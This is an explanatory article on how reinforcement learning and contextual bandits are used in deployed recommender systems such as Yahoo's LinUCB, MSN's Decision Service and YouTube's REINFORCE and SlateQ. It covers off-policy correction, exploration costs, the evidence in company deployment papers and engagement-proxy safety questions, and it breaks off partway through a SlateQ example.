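# Reinforcement learning in deployed recommender and content systems: documented cases and safety questions

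## How does a recommender choose what to show, and where does reinforcement learning come in?

A recommender selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, products or notifications, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X, the product lists of Amazon and the home page of Netflix. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of choices that maximises total reward. Several large platforms have used RL, or a simpler relative called the contextual bandit, to choose videos, news articles and notifications, and more recently to generate recommendations and text. This raises safety questions because the reward is usually some measure of user behaviour, and because a method that optimises over a series of choices accounts for how each choice affects what the user does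 later.

### One visit to a video app

When a person opens a video app, the recommender has a fraction of a second to choose what to show from millions of videos. A candidate generator, which must be fast but need not be accurate, first picks out a few hundred that might suit the person. A ranker, which is a slower and more exact model, then predicts how the person would respond to each one and sorts them. The system then makes adjustments, such as preventing one creator's videos from filling the screen. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, gives this account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He explains that the work is split into stages because a program that scored every post for every user would be millions of times slower than an optimised one.

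Real systems often have more parts. Twitter's published code, *The algorithm*, includes a model that reduces the number of candidates before the compute-intensive ranking begins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a YouTube system in which several candidate generators fed one ranker.

The ordered set of videos on the screen is called the slate. Suppose the person taps the third video, watches for six minutes, ignores the rest and closes the app. The app logs each video it showed, its position, and what the person did with it. Engineers retrain the models on logs from many such visits, every day in some systems, and the retrained models choose the next slate. But the logs contain no responses to videos the app didn't show, and they don't separate a person's taste from the effect of position, since people pay more attention to whatever is at the top.

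Engagement is the general name for measured user behaviour, including clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. Even so, predictions about any single item remain poor. He reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are offered on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

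Companies also care about things other than engagement, such as revenue and keeping users for years. According to Narayanan, engagement is central because nobody has a good way to connect one choice of video to such distant results, whereas engagement provides immediate feedback on every item. It therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one the company cannot measure directly.

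### Three ways to learn from the log

In supervised learning, a model trains on logged records that each pair a user and a video with the user's response, such as a click, a comment, or a view to the end. The model learns to predict that response, and the ranker sorts videos by the prediction. Training usually ignores anything that happens after the response, which is why *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) describes supervised learning as usually "one-shot, myopic".

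A contextual bandit deals with the missing responses. It tries options whose value is uncertain, observes the immediate reward, and shifts towards the options that do well. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, shows the best-looking item most of the time and a random one otherwise. Thompson sampling picks each item with the probability, on current evidence, that it is the best. Both keep the problem simple with an assumption about time:

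P(next context | context, action) = P(next context | context)

One way to model recommendation is to assume that what the app shows doesn't affect the situation in which it makes its next choice. Rawat calls this "a modeling choice, not a fact about the world".

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption. It describes the problem as a Markov decision process, which has the following parts:

- The state is what the system knows when it chooses. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, define it as the sequence of items with which the user has interacted so far.
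- The action is what the system does: show one video, show a whole slate, or send a notification rather than hold it back.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. In a recommender they describe how people behave, and the company does not know them.
- The reward is the number that training maximises, such as minutes watched.
- The policy, written π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to a choice.
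- The horizon is how far ahead the sum of rewards reaches, from one click to many sessions.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a reward down for each step of delay.

The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first choice, r₂ is the reward after the second, and the expectation E averages over what users do when π makes all the choices. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Rawat reports γ = 0.5, with one step a day, for a system that promoted new products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, so a sale a week away counts for 1/128 as much as a sale today.

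### An example with two videos

Suppose the app must choose between two videos, and the reward is minutes watched.

| | Minutes now | Chance of 10 more minutes later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 20% | 12 |
| Video B | 8 | 60% | 14 |

A myopic ranker compares only the immediate rewards, 10 for A and 8 for B, and shows A. A learner that adds up rewards over two steps without discounting compares 12 with 14 and shows B. With a discount factor γ, the totals become 10 + 2γ for A and 8 + 6γ for B, so the learner shows B whenever γ is greater than 0.5. The engineer who sets γ therefore determines which video the user sees without having viewed either one.

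The two-step learner chooses B only because its objective includes what the user is likely to do next, so anything that makes a return visit more likely raises the score. People might come back after video B because it taught them something, or because it stopped before the end of the story. The expected total is 14 in both cases. The myopic ranker gives the return visit no weight, so its training doesn't push it towards either kind of video.

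The example makes RL and supervised learning look more distinct than they are. If an engineer relabelled the log, replacing the minutes spent on each video with the minutes spent over the whole following day, a supervised model would also put B first, as would a bandit with the same delayed reward. But the 60% in the log depends on what the old system showed on the return visit, and a better or worse follow-up would have changed it. Unlike the model trained on the relabelled log, RL values a choice together with the choices the new policy will make afterwards.

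In the strict sense, RL covers only methods that maximise reward summed over a sequence of choices, where one choice can affect the next situation. Lin and colleagues leave bandits out of their survey on this ground, as "different from full RL". Rawat classes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT language models, as a single-step bandit despite its name, because the model writes one response to a prompt, a second model scores it, and the episode ends.

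Facebook's engineers built a test for the distinction into Horizon, their RL platform. According to Rawat, the tool fits a model of next states and rewards to the logged data and makes two checks. If no feature of the state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure and a supervised score is enough. If no feature both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. Facebook argued for using RL on notifications because much of a notification's value arrives long after the decision to send it, and the supervised system then in use could not capture that value.

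### What most platforms run

Most deployed ranking is not RL. It is supervised prediction, with weights that people set by hand. Facebook's formula of 2018 for "meaningful social interactions", which Narayanan pieced together from company statements and leaked documents, has roughly this form:

score = affinity × Σ wᵢ · P(i)

P(i) is the predicted probability that the user will respond to the post in way i, for instance with a like or a comment. Machine learning supplies these probabilities. Engineers choose the weights wᵢ, and the affinity term adjusts the result for how close the user is to the person who posted. Narayanan interprets that term as a deliberate counterweight that favours friends and family, giving up some short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction that the model cannot measure. In such a system, any concern for the long term comes from the people who design the formula.

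Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found an engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. An accompanying file gave the weights for different types of engagement. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that these weights, taken at face value, count a like as half a retweet and a reply that the tweet's author answers as 75 retweets.

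The company, by then renamed X, released new code on January 20, 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from the AI company xAI, now ranks the posts, and that predicted probabilities of engagement have replaced hand-engineered features. The May 2026 version of the code (X, 2026) still has two stages, retrieval and then ranking. A larger model may predict better, but sorting posts by the predicted next response is still supervised ranking. Such a ranker influences its users, and each retraining uses behaviour that earlier rankings helped to produce, but the training objective does not reward that influence.

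*RecoMind* (2025), a framework for applying RL within a session, reports that RL is rarely deployed in web-scale recommenders, partly because moving an existing pipeline from supervised learning to RL is costly and risky. Rawat finds that companies that have deployed RL have confined it to a narrow component, such as one candidate generator among several, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

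### How to read a company's deployment paper

Much of the public record on these systems consists of papers by the companies' own engineers, and the strength of their evidence varies widely. Simulation is the weakest kind of evidence. Good results with artificial users show only that a policy works in that simulator, and they tend to be better than results in live use. In Rawat's review of RL across industries, gains ranged from tens of percent to more than 100% in simulations and historical backtests, but from a fraction of a percent to a few percent in live use. Researchers keep building simulators because live testing has drawbacks of its own. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), which proposes language-model agents as substitute users, lists these drawbacks as money, time and a worse experience for the people in the test.

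Offline data, meaning logs of real behaviour, is somewhat better. Lin and colleagues claim that RL methods often beat supervised ones, and they support this with results on two Amazon datasets. On the beauty products dataset, the best supervised method had a hit ratio of 9.3%, and the RL methods had 14.6% to 15.9%. The hit ratio is how often a list contains an item that the user later chose, according to the logs. No user saw these lists, so the figures don't measure how anyone would have responded to them.

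Off-policy evaluation is meant to close that gap by estimating from old logs how well a new policy would have performed. It uses importance weights, which correct for differences in how often the old and new policies make a given choice, or a learned model of user responses. Which system looks better can depend heavily on the measure. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), an RL candidate generator trailed supervised models by a modest margin on standard retrieval metrics but led on every off-policy estimate. The paper treats these estimates, which rely on a model of user feedback, as its main evidence.

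Rawat used a simulated pricing market, where the true value of each policy was known, to test how badly such estimates can go wrong. Using a log of randomised discounts, one common estimator ranked six candidate policies no better than chance (a rank correlation of −0.04). The best policy spent three quarters of its time in conditions that the log barely covered. With a log from a mixture of seven past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

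A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns some real users to the new system and others to the old one. It is the first kind of evidence that measures an effect on people, though only on the chosen metrics and only while the test lasts. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranker that learns from survey answers as well as behaviour. In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, watch time, likes and reported satisfaction all rose. The paper concludes that the method leads to "sustained user value", but a seven-day test is too short to establish that.

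Reported gains are relative to a system that already works well, and most are small. For someone who watches an hour a day, a 0.5% gain in watch time is 18 seconds a day. A large percentage is a reason to check what was compared. The Taobao system raised page views by 8.67% and sales value by 18.03% in a one-week test, but these figures cover only new items, and the baseline was a plain click-prediction model.

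Full launch, when a company moves all its users to the new system, ranks highest because it means the result was good enough for the company to act on. It adds little measurement, since no control group remains after a complete rollout. Launched systems have also been selected from many candidates. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes AI agents that automate experiments on industrial recommenders, reports 1,586 completed evaluations and nine production launch records, all for candidates that engineers had picked. It warns of a "KEEP ratchet", in which a variant that looks better by luck becomes the new baseline and the apparent progress later fails to reproduce. If 1,586 variants had no real benefit and each was tested at a 5% false-positive rate, about 79 would still look like improvements.

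Companies have little reason to write up the variants that failed, and they seldom publish measures of harm. Rawat notes that YouTube's paper on its RL system reports no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity. YouTube may have had none, or it may not have described them. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies by major platform companies on the effects of their own algorithms.

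## Where have platforms used bandits to choose content?

Yahoo's front page was one of the early places where contextual bandits were tested. In 2009 its most prominent panel, the Today Module, featured one story from a pool that editors picked by hand and refreshed every hour. New stories had no click record and many visitors had no history, so a model trained on past behaviour had little data to use. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats each visit as one round of a bandit problem. The action is the choice of featured article, the context is what Yahoo knows about the visitor, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

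### How LinUCB picks an article

Their algorithm, LinUCB, scores every article in the pool for each visitor:

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the visitor. The weights θ come from earlier clicks on the article, so xᵀθ is the predicted click rate. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by the constant α. The matrix A records what kinds of visitor have already seen the article, and the bonus is large when few of them resembled the current visitor. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, observes whether the visitor clicks, and updates θ and A for that article only.

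The arithmetic is easy to follow if x is just the number 1 for everybody. A is then one more than the number of times the article has appeared, the predicted click rate is clicks divided by A, and the bonus is α/√A. With invented figures and α = 0.5:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Predicted click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 9,999 | 500 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Article 2 | 399 | 16 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

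LinUCB shows article 2, even though its predicted click rate is lower. If visitors keep clicking on it 4% of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 700 more showings LinUCB returns to article 1. Those showings produce about seven fewer clicks than article 1 would have. If article 2's true click rate is 7%, LinUCB keeps showing it, while a rule that always showed the article with the highest predicted click rate would have stayed with article 1.

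Yahoo's version of x had six numbers. Five of them condensed more than 1,000 categories of demographic, geographic and behavioural data into measures of how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of users. The sixth was a constant.

The test data came from a random sample of page views in May 2009 for which Yahoo picked the featured article at random. Researchers tuned each algorithm on one day's 4.7 million events and compared the algorithms on about 36 million events from a later week. The results below give click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice. "Deployment" traffic always gets the article with the best current estimate, while "learning" traffic also includes the experiments that produce those estimates.

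| Rule | Deployment | Deployment, learning from 1% of the data | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, same for all visitors | 1.596 | 1.234 | 1.326 |
| Uncertainty bonus, same for all visitors | 1.594 | 1.354 | 1.569 |
| Epsilon-greedy, personalised | 1.769 | 1.262 | 1.309 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 | 1.647 |

The paper's main result is a 12.5% gain in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of the gain came from personalisation, since epsilon-greedy with the same information about visitors was only 1.5% behind LinUCB. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB led personalised epsilon-greedy by 9.5%.

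### Testing a new rule on an old log

These figures come from replay, which tests a new rule on a log of randomly chosen articles instead of on live visitors. For each visit in turn, LinUCB receives the visitor's details and the available articles, and picks an article. If its pick matches the article the visitor saw, replay counts the visit and LinUCB learns from the recorded response. Otherwise, replay discards the visit, because the log doesn't show how the visitor would have responded to a different article. The rule's estimated click rate is the share of kept visits that led to a click.

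Replay depends on the old system having chosen articles at random. With K articles in the pool, every pick has a 1 in K chance of a match, whoever the visitor is, so the visits that replay keeps are a fair sample of all visits. If the old system had instead shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, most matches for a new rule that showed sports to everybody would come from fans' visits, and the rule's estimated click rate would be too high.

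Replay needs a lot of data. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used about 40 million random events from ten days in November 2009. About 20 articles were available at any moment, so only about 2 million events would match a given rule.

They also checked replay against live traffic. For a rule that showed everyone the current most popular article, the replayed click rate was close to the live one on each day. They then ran three epsilon-greedy bandits on real visitors. Editors sometimes forced an article onto the page, which changed the live click rates, so they tested only whether replay was wrong by the same factor for different bandits. A slope of 1 in their comparison would mean that it was. The slope was 1.019 over 16 days in 2009, when they compared the most-popular bandit with one that divided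 visitors by age and gender, and 1.113 over 18 days in 2010, when they compared it with a fully personalised one. They took these results as support for using replay to compare models. But a discrepancy of about 11% is almost as large as LinUCB's 12.5% gain, so the size of that gain in live use is uncertain.

Replay in this form needs a log in which every article was equally likely to appear. If the old system favoured some items, engineers can still use its log, provided that they recorded the probability of each choice. As Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, explain, the estimate then multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight:

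V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] r

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the old one, r is the logged reward, and N is the number of records. An item that π₀ showed with probability 1 in 1,000 can get a weight of up to 1,000, so a few chance clicks can distort the estimate. If π₀ never showed the item, the log contains no evidence about it.

### Microsoft's live test on MSN

Microsoft tested a contextual bandit against human editors. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how the MSN home page used Microsoft's Decision Service, a general-purpose bandit system, to order a few dozen articles that editors had already selected. The context for a logged-in visitor included age, location and the topics of earlier clicks. The reward was a click on the article in the most prominent position, and the service also used the resulting policy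 to fill the other positions.

The control group saw the editors' ordering, which had beaten MSN's earlier attempts at machine learning. The click rate rose by more than 25% over two weeks in one segment of the page, and by 5.3% in a second segment with ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved. MSN made the system the default for logged-in users in early 2016.

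News goes out of date quickly, so it suits a method that keeps learning. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and then froze it, its click rate was 73% of a freshly trained policy's on the second day and 46% on the third. MSN therefore installed a new model every five minutes. But rapid learning can favour articles that attract fast clicks (the paper's example is "clickbait"). The Decision Service corrected for this by waiting the same length of time before learning from each record, which was ten minutes on MSN. This removes the advantage of a fast click, but a click on a misleading headline still receives the full reward.

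The method also depends on an accurate log. MSN's editors sometimes override the algorithm, for instance to keep breaking news at the top, which makes the recorded probabilities wrong. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in 10% of the training records. Performance estimated during training then differed from performance on test data by a factor of three, compared with less than 5% when the records were correct.

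### Pictures, shelves and new videos

Netflix used bandits to choose the picture that represents a film or series. In the company's slides for QCon (2018), a software conference, the context is the member, the device and the page, and the action is the choice of image. The slides use an epsilon-greedy rule as an example. Netflix screened candidate models by replay, then tested the most promising ones live against bandits that didn't personalise. According to Reforge's summary of an article by Ashok Chandrashekar, a research manager at Netflix, personalisation significantly improved core metrics. The summary doesn't include a figure for the improvement.

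Spotify's home page consists of shelves, rows of music or podcasts that each come with an explanation of why they are there. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) presented Bart, a bandit for recommendations with explanations, and reported offline and online experiments with it. Spotify published further work on bandits, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, in 2025.

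YouTube's problem was much larger, because LinUCB has to score every available item and YouTube receives millions of new videos a day. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's solution. A neural network first places users and videos in a common space, where a short distance suggests a good match. The system groups users into clusters and links each cluster only to the nearest videos. A variant of LinUCB then learns in real time how good each link is. The action is choosing which new or little-known video to try, and the reward comes from users' direct feedback.

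Google used the system to test new videos on a small share of traffic and promote the good ones to everyone else. It also used the system with the aim of increasing the number of videos YouTube could recommend. Yi and colleagues report that both uses significantly improved the platform's main metrics in live experiments. They present exploration as a remedy for the feedback loop in which a system trained on past engagement keeps recommending whatever was already popular.

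### Deployments since 2025

Recent deployments often choose something other than individual articles or videos. Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform, uses a contextual bandit to arrange the catalogue of contests each user sees. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes how the system was tested live against the existing catalogue in two large-scale stages and extended to all of Dream11's users from May 2025. Whereas Yahoo and MSN had rewarded only clicks, Dream11 uses a weighted sum of revenue (weight 1.0), short-term engagement (0.5) and long-term retention (0.5).

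*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes an online shop that uses a bandit to select and order the top seven blocks of recommendations on a page. The paper focuses on fast responses, continuous learning and integration with the shop's existing systems, and does not claim a new algorithm.

The results are not always positive. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports on push notifications at a large consumer marketplace, where a test lasting several weeks sent users one of about five messages, chosen almost at random. The researchers used these data to compare several rewards for training a bandit, but none produced a policy that clearly beat the one already in use. The marketplace then ran a new test in which LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, chose among five messages, with 10% of the choices made at random.

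### What exploration costs, and who pays

A bandit learns by sometimes showing people items that it predicts they will like less, which reduces clicks. In the Yahoo data, learning traffic under epsilon-greedy without personalisation produced 17% fewer clicks than deployment traffic (1.326 against 1.596). The gap was smaller under LinUCB, at 8% (1.647 against 1.795), because LinUCB concentrates its experiments on articles that could plausibly be the best. Purely random choice, which replay requires, produced 44% fewer clicks than LinUCB's deployment traffic.

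These are replay estimates, and they count only lost clicks. A dull news story does little harm, and Yahoo's editors had already approved every article in the pool. Choosing at random from unvetted videos could do more harm. Yi and colleagues note that exploration can make the experience worse for users in the short term, and that platforms typically limit it, for example to 1% of daily traffic. On MSN, 33% of choices were random, though only among articles that editors had selected. The 25% gain presumably already accounts for the losses from this exploration.

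How a platform assigns experiments determines which users they disadvantage. In May 2009, Yahoo drew a new random sample for each page view, so a visitor would probably leave the sample by reloading the page. For the later replay study, Yahoo assigned visitors by browser cookie, which kept the same people on random articles until their cookie changed. The benefits mostly go to other people. Later visitors get better choices, and makers of new videos get an audience they might not have found.

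Exploration worsens recommendations most at the start, when a new bandit has little data. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from ordinary A/B tests to predict whether a bandit would do better before it is deployed to users. YouTube's RL system explores more gently by sampling from its policy, and some safe exploration methods limit the expected loss in advance.

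### What the bandit assumption leaves out

A bandit ignores any effect of its choices on later visits, so the best choice for the whole sequence is the best choice at each visit. Li and colleagues point out that this removes the need for "temporal credit assignment" (working out which earlier choice led to a later reward) and makes bandits much easier to evaluate.

The researchers' own data contradicted the assumption. Visitors who returned while the same article was still at the top saw it repeatedly, and the researchers thought each repeat probably made a click less likely. They therefore counted consecutive views of one article as a single visit. That correction was enough for measuring click rates, but the bandit still cannot learn that repetition tires people unless someone adds the number of previous views to the context. Even then, it would react to a tired visitor without accounting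 for how its choices might tire the next one.

A bandit therefore cannot give up a click today to introduce a topic that the visitor would follow for months. For the same reason, it has little incentive to influence people over time. If an article makes its readers angrier and more likely to click tomorrow, those later clicks add nothing to the value that the bandit assigns to showing the article today. The bandit may still show the article to get today's click, and it will adapt to the angrier readers when they return.

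That protection depends on the reward arriving immediately. Dream11's reward includes long-term retention, so its bandit is rewarded for choices that bring users back, however they do it. Engineers can also favour such choices when they decide which version of a system to keep. MSN used sessions per user to check its bandit, and a company that repeatedly keeps the version with the most return visits selects for effects on later behaviour, even if each version learns only from clicks.

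## How did YouTube put reinforcement learning into its recommendations?

In 2019, Google researchers published two papers about reinforcement learning on YouTube, one for each main stage of its recommender. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a candidate generator, which picks videos that might be shown. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, changed the ranker, which puts those videos in order. Unlike Yahoo's and MSN's bandits, both systems took into account what a viewer did in the hours or days after a recommendation. Both teams tested their systems on real viewers.

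### Learning from what viewers do next

The REINFORCE system was one of YouTube's many candidate generators. It could propose candidates for the home page or the panel beside a video, but the ranker determined what appeared there.

The policy's state comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads a viewer's history one video at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers, s. The network also takes in the page, the device and the time. Each video a has its own list of numbers, vₐ, and the policy gives a video more probability the better the two lists match:

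π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ/T) / Σ exp(s·v/T)

The sum runs over every video in a catalogue of millions. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly.

A video that the viewer does not click earns a reward of zero. For clicked videos, Chen and colleagues state only that the reward reflects different user activities. Training adds up the rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, which covers an evening's viewing but not whether the person still uses YouTube a month later. The summary of the viewer also omits unclicked videos, because the researchers assumed that people had probably not noticed them. The policy therefore cannot distinguish a video that someone overlooked from one that they deliberately avoided.

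REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, raises the probability of each choice in proportion to the reward that followed it:

∇J = E[ Σ Rₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Adjusting the network's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇J raises expected reward fastest. Rₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from choice t onwards.

The formula is easiest to derive for a single choice. Expected reward is then J = Σ π(a)R(a). Adjusting the parameters changes only the probabilities, so ∇J = Σ R(a)∇π(a). Because ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), this becomes:

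∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

The gradient is an average over the videos that the policy π would choose. An engineer who could show videos according to π, record the rewards and take the average would have an unbiased estimate of it.

### Why logs from older policies mislead

YouTube's engineers could not train their policy, π, only on data from its own recommendations, because they collected data every few hours and updated the policy many times before a new version reached viewers. They also trained on logs from YouTube's other recommenders, which followed very different policies. An average over such a log reflects the choices of the policies that generated it, written β, rather than the choices π would make.

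Chen and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward equals its number. The old policy favours the worst items, showing item i with probability (11−i)/55. Without a correction, REINFORCE raises each item's probability according to its reward multiplied by how often it appears in the log, so item i ends with a share proportional to i(11−i).

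| Item | Reward | Share under the old policy | Share after uncorrected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% |

The best item ends up with the same share as the worst. Average reward rises from 4 to 5.5, but always choosing item 10 would earn 10.

The remedy is to multiply and divide by the old policy's probability, which changes nothing in the sum:

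Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ β(a) × [π(a)/β(a)] × R(a) ∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's choices, with each record multiplied by the importance weight π(a)/β(a), so it can be estimated from the log. If the new policy starts by giving every item a 10% chance, a record of item 10 has a weight of 5.5 and a record of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. With these weights, the simulated learner settled on item 10.

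Computing the weights requires β, which YouTube had not recorded. The log came from several recommenders, some of which the team did not control and some of which always made the same choice in the same situation. The researchers therefore estimated β by adding a second output to the network, trained to predict what the mixture of recommenders would show. If one recommender always shows video A to a certain kind of viewer and another always shows video B, this output treats the two recommenders as a single policy that picks between A and B at random.

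### What the correction leaves out

For a series of choices, the exact weight has three parts:

ωₜ = [dπ(sₜ)/dβ(sₜ)] × [π(aₜ|sₜ)/β(aₜ|sₜ)] × [the product of π/β over all later choices]

The first part compares how often the new and old policies bring viewers into the situation sₜ. The middle part compares how likely the two policies are to make the same choice in that situation. The product does the same for later choices, which also helped to produce the reward Rₜ. Multiplying many ratios can give extreme values (ten ratios of 2 make 1,024), so a few records can dominate the estimate. Chen and colleagues kept only the middle part, a first-order approximation that adds some bias but makes the gradient much steadier. The bias is limited when the new policy stays close to the old one.

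The approximation loses part of RL's advantage over supervised learning on relabelled data, because the reward credited to a video included later viewing that older recommenders had shaped. As Rawat notes, the method corrects for which video the log contains but not for the later choices that affected the reward. Continuous retraining reduces this problem, since a launched policy's own choices enter the next log, but the ranker and the other candidate generators still help determine what the viewer sees afterwards.

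Even a single ratio can be very large, so Chen and colleagues capped the weight at e³, or about 20. They also tried to steady the estimate by rescaling the weights and by penalising the policy for moving away from β, but neither improved the results further.

### Filling a page instead of one slot

With the standard correction, REINFORCE learns to pick the single best video. YouTube needed a set. Chen and colleagues modelled the set as K independent draws from the policy with duplicates removed, so a video with probability p appears with probability:

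α = 1 − (1−p)ᴷ

Training then maximises reward under α instead of p. By the chain rule, this multiplies each update by the derivative of α:

λ = K(1−p)ᴷ⁻¹

For K = 16, the value that YouTube used, the formulas give:

| Policy's probability p | Chance of appearing in the set | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

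When the policy rarely picks a promising video, the training update that raises its probability is almost 16 times as strong as it would otherwise be. Once a video is nearly certain to appear, that update shrinks almost to zero, which leaves probability for other videos.

In a simulation with K = 2, one item earned a reward of 10, another earned 9 and the other eight earned 1 each. Under the standard correction, the policy put almost all its probability on the best item and barely distinguished the second-best from the poor ones. Under the top-K correction, it split its probability between the two good items, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4 by Rawat's reading of the chart.

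The derivation assumes that a viewer engages with at most one video in the set and that a video's value does not depend on the videos shown beside it, though on a real page it often does. For example, sixteen recordings of the same concert might each have a high expected reward, but few people would want more than one of them, and the formula does not account for this.

### Exploring by sampling from the policy

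Chen and colleagues ruled out epsilon-greedy exploration because showing random videos on YouTube would most likely produce inappropriate recommendations. They sampled from the policy instead. A fast search first finds the most probable videos, many more than the system will return. The system always returns a few of the most probable ones and fills the remaining places by sampling from the others in proportion to their probabilities.

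Viewers are therefore unlikely to be shown something completely unsuitable. But the system explores only among videos that the model already rates as plausible, so if the model wrongly rates a good video near zero, the video isn't shown and viewers' responses can't correct the rating.

### The live tests of REINFORCE

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the system one after another on YouTube, in experiments lasting several days. A dash means they give no figure.

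| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy, with training unchanged | No significant change | – |
| Adding exploration data to training | +0.07% | – |
| Adding the off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Replacing it with the top-K correction (K = 16) | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the weight cap from e³ to e⁵ (about 20 to 148) | −0.52% | – |

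To test the effect of exploration data, the researchers divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. They trained one model on data from the large group and a small group that received fixed recommendations, and a second on data from the large group and the other small group, which received sampled recommendations. Both models had the same amount of data, so the second model's 0.07% gain came from the variety of its data. The researchers expected a larger gain once every user contributed such data.

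The importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. This fits the simulation, in which an uncorrected learner kept favouring whatever its predecessors favoured. The effect on viewers is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users "are indeed getting more enjoyment". But viewing time did not change significantly, so people were probably watching slightly less of each video, and someone might also open more videos because the earlier ones disappointed. When the top-K correction later raised viewing time but lowered the number of videos viewed, the researchers counted that as an improvement too.

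The top-K result is the strongest of the set. In a later test, changing K from 16 back to 1 reduced viewing time by 0.66%, close to the size of the original gain. Compared with K = 16, viewing time was 0.35% lower with K = 2, about the same with K = 32, and 0.15% higher with K = 8. The gains in the table cannot be added together, because each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test.

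Chen and colleagues suggest that raising the cap led to the drop because, with larger weights, the policy can overfit to a few logged choices that happened to earn a high reward.

None of these tests shows that looking 4 to 10 hours ahead was worthwhile. In every comparison, both groups' models used the same reward function, and in the simulations no choice affected the next situation. As Rawat observes, how much the long horizon contributed remains an open question. The tests support the narrower claim that correcting for the source of the log, and training for a set of videos instead of one, made an already sophisticated system slightly better at its chosen metrics. Those metrics measured how much people watched, so the tests cannot settle claims that YouTube radicalised viewers.

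### SlateQ: valuing a page one video at a time

Ie and colleagues developed SlateQ, which learns a Q-value (the total discounted reward to expect after an action) instead of adjusting the policy directly as REINFORCE does. Learning Q-values is difficult here because each action is a whole page. Ten items chosen from 500 candidates can make roughly 10²⁷ ordered pages, so no system could try every page even once.

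SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions. A viewer chooses at most one video from a page, and what happens next depends only on the video chosen, not on the ones left unwatched. The value of a page A then splits into the values of its videos, each weighted by the chance that the viewer picks it:

Q(s,A) = Σ P(i|s,A) × Q̄(s,i)

Here Q̄(s,i) is the long-term value of video i if the viewer clicks it. The probability of a click depends on the appeal v of each option, including the option of clicking nothing:

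P(i|s,A) = v(i) / Σ v(j)

Most recommenders already predict clicks, so the only new quantity to learn is one value per video.

Ie and colleagues give an example with three videos and room for two.

| Option | Appeal | Long-term value if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No click | 1 | 0 |
| Video a | 2 | 0.8 |
| Video b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Video b₂ | 1 | 1 |

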